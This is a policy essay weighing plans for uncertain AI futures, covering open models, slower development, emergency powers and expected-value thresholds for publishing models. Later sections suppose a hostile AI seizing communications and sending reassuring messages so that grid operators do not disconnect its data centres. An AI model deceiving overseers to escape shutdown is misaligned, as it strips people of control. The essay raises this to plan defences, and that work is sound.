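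The comparison also leaves out how likely each plan is to happen. A plan half as good but four times as likely could easily be the better one to work towards, even if it falls short of the minimum. A retraining programme can also be worth its cost without settling the future of humanity.

Planners who like the challenge but not the treaty could still use the three conditions that Plan A tries to meet. No company or country should be able to use AI to dominate the rest, AI should not become more capable than people can safely control, and people whose work is no longer needed should have an income that doesn't depend on wages. Supporters of a ban, a national lead or slower domestic regulation could test a plan against all three without first agreeing on Plan A's merits.

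## Planning for good and catastrophic outcomes together

A government could plan separately for sharing abundance and preventing disaster, but it couldn't always carry out both plans. The first might involve publishing the most capable AI models so that small firms and poor countries can use them, while the second might involve restricting access to those same models. The government has to choose before it knows which future it is in, and it can't recall a model after publishing it.

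Whistleblower protection, early detection of new pathogens, spare hospital capacity and many other measures would be useful whether AI turned out to be a technology like the internet or became hostile. The hard cases are measures that would help in one future and do harm in the other, such as wide access to powerful models, slower development and emergency powers for governments.

### Resilience over restriction

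*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight Institute, describes this dilemma. Its authors, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society gradually and stayed under human control. People who expect uncontrollable superintelligence want only a few closely watched companies to have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to exploit or dominate others, and spreading AI widely is often the defence against that. They doubt that a compromise between the two approaches would work.

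Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing now so that society can absorb a shock and recover. They sort the measures into four groups and expect three to help in any future: protecting foundations of democracy such as the free press, building expertise in government, and setting up defences such as early warning systems. They accept that the fourth group, which includes open models and competition between regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

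They reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can get powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open models. The knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. Restriction also creates single points of failure. If thousands of services depend on one model, one flaw exposes them all, and if the model leaks, a society that relied on secrecy has no other defence.

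*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that ordinary safeguards work only while AI is not much more capable than people. A good password stops most criminals but not a determined national intelligence service. The only reliable protection against an opponent like that is not to have it as an enemy, which for AI means solving alignment.

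The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertain risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project replies that people shouldn't treat an uncertain danger as certainly absent. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a global COVID-19 pandemic was unlikely because it required several unproven assumptions, and by the time anyone could prove them it was too late to prepare.

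The AI Futures Project is right about uncertainty. That uncertainty can justify preparing for a danger, but it doesn't show that restriction would work. Resilience has limits too, since better hospital software would do little against an AI that could outthink every defender.

### What both camps would support

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by members of both camps. They agreed that AI would stay a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that the results would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

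They also agreed on several policies. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their models. Governments need their own technical experts. Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems, and no company should be able to let AI improve itself rapidly in secret. Both would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage the danger, but AI 2027 predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

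Some of the shared forecasts already look less secure. Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites OpenAI's accounts of AI runs that constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. The forecast hasn't clearly failed, because mathematics needs no laboratory and people may have chosen the problems. But a plan that relied on it would need an early review.

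Narayanan and Kapoor also say, in a passage quoted in the Asterisk text, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement (repeatedly improving itself). A government could treat recursive self-improvement as a signpost for reconsidering open models.

### Wide access to powerful models

Wide access to AI gives defenders the same tools as attackers. Programs that find software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026) that these programs made computers safer because defenders could use them with deeper access to their own systems than attackers had. Wide access also spreads power, since people who can run a good model themselves depend less on the few companies that own the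 best ones.

However, nobody can patch the human body against a new virus the way companies patch software, within days. One group with a dangerous model and a laboratory might do more harm than millions of honest users could undo. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences. Both favour screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also helps against terrorists who don't use AI. But if the AI itself is the attacker, wide access mainly creates more copies that could escape control.

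Falling computing costs limit how long a restriction on AI access can work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Restricting access therefore gives only temporary protection, which is valuable mainly if hospitals use the time to fix their systems.

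### Slower development

Slower development gives alignment researchers, courts and unemployment offices more time. The extra time matters most where a mistake would be permanent, which is why Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040. Even if AI remains a normal technology, workers would have longer to retrain.

The cost is that people have to wait for whatever good AI would do. Suppose AI would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year. A five-year delay would then cost five million lives. Among about eight billion people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it cost only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

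5 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.06 percentage points.

Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent should accept the delay if they think it would reduce the chance by even a tiny fraction, but anyone who puts it at zero should refuse any delay.

A delay could also increase the danger. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so powerful that the United States mustn't slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. This is a strong objection to one country slowing down alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that both sides can verify.

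### Emergency powers

A dangerous AI could spread within hours, but a parliament usually needs weeks or months to pass a law. The power to disconnect a data centre is therefore of little use unless officials already have it when a crisis begins. Creating the power in advance also lets parliament set limits on it calmly, whereas a frightened president who has to improvise may act without any.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their follow-up in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who discussed whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They say he agrees that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons justify extraordinary government action, including bans on selling some models.

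The Knight Institute essay lists three features that make an intervention more extraordinary: it acts against harms that haven't happened yet, it burdens people who aren't responsible for them, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to encrypted communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect demands for control to escalate, because each restriction on AI would become ineffective as the technology spread.

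*AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that governments tend to favour small, well-organised groups and have little incentive to deal with misalignment. A worse problem is that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. A government with both emergency powers and obedient AI might never give up the powers, so a measure meant to prevent one catastrophe could lead to another.

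Narayanan and Kapoor would rather repair ordinary policymaking, although they admit that the US government is bad at coordinating the many agencies resilience requires. AI could advance too quickly for that repair to be finished in time. In the meantime, parliament could grant a narrow power, such as disconnecting a named facility for 72 hours. A court would have to approve any extension. This would allow a fast response without handing over general control, but it would not be enough for a threat that lasted months.

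### A threshold of about 2 per cent

Suppose publishing a model would gain 1 in a favourable world and lose 50 in a catastrophic one, and that *p* is the probability of the catastrophic world. The expected result is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 50 = 1 − 51p,

so publishing is worthwhile only if *p* is below 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

Informed people's estimates fall on both sides of that line. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38 per cent of computer scientists put the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction at 10 per cent or more. Given the invented gains and losses above, the superforecaster should publish and the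 expert shouldn't, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

The loss of 50 is just as uncertain. If the gain stays at 1, the threshold changes as follows.

| Loss in the catastrophic world | Publish if catastrophe is less likely than |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.2% |

Narayanan and Kapoor think restriction might make catastrophes worse. If they are right, publishing could be worthwhile however likely a catastrophe is.

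Better scenarios can improve estimates of the loss. A writer who traces what people would do with a published model may find that the loss is nearer 5 than 50. But scenarios don't show how likely the catastrophic world is, and forecasts based on trends are limited too. Genewein and colleagues warn that uncertainty increases so fast under exponential growth that a median forecast may not be much use for a decision. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If the true figure were fivefold, the total after ten years would be about a thousand times smaller.

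A planner could avoid probabilities by minimising the largest regret, but that rule would forbid publication even if catastrophe had a one-in-a-million chance, because a regret of 50 is larger than a regret of 1. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject probabilities, since there is no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate them from. They prefer policies that people with very different values can accept and that do no harm if their assumptions fail. Their approach is sensible for choosing among mild measures, but a government still has to allow or forbid publication. Whether or not it states a probability, it can justify allowing publication on the numbers above only if it thinks the risk is below 2 per cent.

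A more practical approach is to look for a measure whose possible loss is closer in size to its possible gain. For example, a company could let anyone use a model through the company's servers and cut off access if something went wrong. If this gained 0.8 and lost 5, the threshold would be nearly 14 per cent (0.8/5.8). The superforecaster, the expert and somebody who puts the risk at 10 per cent could all support the same policy.

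### Disagreement about the favourable outcome

The calculation assumes that everyone agrees which world is favourable. Post-growth economists, who reject rising GDP as a goal for rich countries, would dispute that. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an AI boom could be an environmental catastrophe, because when production becomes more efficient, people usually produce more instead of using fewer resources. In AI 2040, by one reviewer's figures, output grows about 61-fold in seven years. Resource use per unit of output would have to fall by more than 98 per cent to keep total use at today's level, which O'Neill and colleagues already consider too high.

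They would replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting every essential need while staying within every environmental limit. Their proposals include caps on data centres' energy use, public or cooperative ownership of AI companies, and a preference for specialised tools over autonomous agents. They would rather guarantee people jobs than pay a basic income, which they fear would leave people without a purpose. Across 417 occupations, they found that the jobs most exposed to automation in 2013 tended to be less satisfying than others. On 2023 estimates, this pattern had weakened or even reversed, because AI now threatens work such as teaching and therapy.

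Their case against unlimited growth is stronger than their case that ending it would make AI safe. They suggest that AI developed in a growth-driven economy would learn to pursue growth as its own goal, but they report no experiment that shows this. A cooperative could also lose control of its AI, though it might feel less pressure to hurry.

The main difficulty for a planner is that the same boom can count as a gain for one group and a loss for another, and a better probability estimate won't resolve that disagreement. The groups may still support the same measure for a while. Plan A caps chips and robots to preserve a balance of power, and post-growth economists would cap energy use to protect the climate. Both sides could vote for the same limit on data centres, then disagree when one wanted to raise it.

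### Losing influence while things improve

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow decline in which institutions stop serving people. This decline is hard to plan for because each step can look like an improvement. For example, a city lets AI allocate housing because it is faster and fairer than the old office, and a political party lets AI write its programme because the result wins votes. Incomes rise, and people say in surveys that they are satisfied. The problem appears only when residents want something different and find that no official understands the system well enough to change it.

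People might keep their influence if everyone had a loyal AI representative to protect their money and votes. A cheap, capable representative could negotiate for them all day and follow laws they had no time to read. But this would help people with little property the least, and it would work only if a loyal AI could compete with one that puts growth above everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about slow harms such as inequality and concentrated power. They doubt that these would threaten human survival, but they and people who disagree with them would both have a reason to watch for such harms.

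A plan that monitors only growth, income and employment would miss a decline in human influence, so planners would have to measure that influence directly. Suppose officials overrule an AI system's recommendations in 10 per cent of cases one year and 1 per cent the next. The system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped checking. An auditor could find out which by planting mistakes and counting how many the officials catch. This wouldn't show whether voters could still change the office's purpose.

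### When nobody can carry out the plan

A contingency plan works only if somebody notices the trigger, has the authority to act and can send orders. Extinction would leave nobody to do this. A hostile AI might defeat the plan just by controlling communications, and after a coup, the officials in charge of the plan may be the people it was meant to stop. Resilience has the same limit, because a society can't recover without survivors who are free to act.

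Measures against extinction have to work before it happens. Food stores and backup hospitals could save millions of lives in a disaster that killed a tenth of the population, but they are useless if no one survives. A planner who spends the whole budget on recovery therefore leaves the risk of extinction unaddressed.

Orders given in advance can help if communications fail. British prime ministers write letters to the commanders of nuclear submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Similarly, grid operators could have standing orders to disconnect certain data centres if they lose contact with the authorities for several hours. But a storm might also cut contact and trigger the order, and an AI that knew the rule could prevent the disconnection by sending reassuring messages. Having several independent authorities would make a coup harder but would slow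 decisions in every other emergency.

### Keeping choices reversible, and the cost of waiting

Since nobody knows which future is coming, it makes sense to prefer decisions that a later government can undo. MacAskill similarly calls for keeping options open in his account of viatopia. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should focus on this because AI could transform society within ten years, nobody knows what its benefits and risks will be, and some government oversight is inevitable. It also warns that uncertainty makes delay tempting, although delay has its own risks. Keeping options open takes work now, since a government can't carry out inspections, for example, without trained inspectors.

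In the earlier example, if the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, publishing the model now has an expected value of 0.49. Suppose a year of tests would show for certain whether the planner is in the favourable world, but the delay would lose a fifth of the benefit. She would then publish only in that world, so waiting would have an expected value of 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79, and she should wait. If the delay lost more than about half the benefit, she should publish now.

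Real tests are less reliable. If they missed the danger half the time, the value of waiting would fall to about 0.54, only slightly more than the value of publishing at once. If nobody ran good tests during the delay, waiting would be worse than publishing at once.

Some decisions that are legally reversible cannot be reversed in practice. A government may keep the legal right to switch off a medical AI, but after ten years the hospitals may no longer have enough staff to manage without it. Preserving the ability to switch it off means paying people to practise work that the AI does better, which is hard to defend in every budget before their skills are needed.

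Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. A patient who dies before a treatment arrives can't benefit from a wiser decision later, and a foreign government willing to sign a treaty may lose the next election. If the cost of running a dangerous model falls fourfold a year and a government takes two years to decide whether to restrict it, the model will by then cost a sixteenth as much to run, and many more people will be able to afford it.
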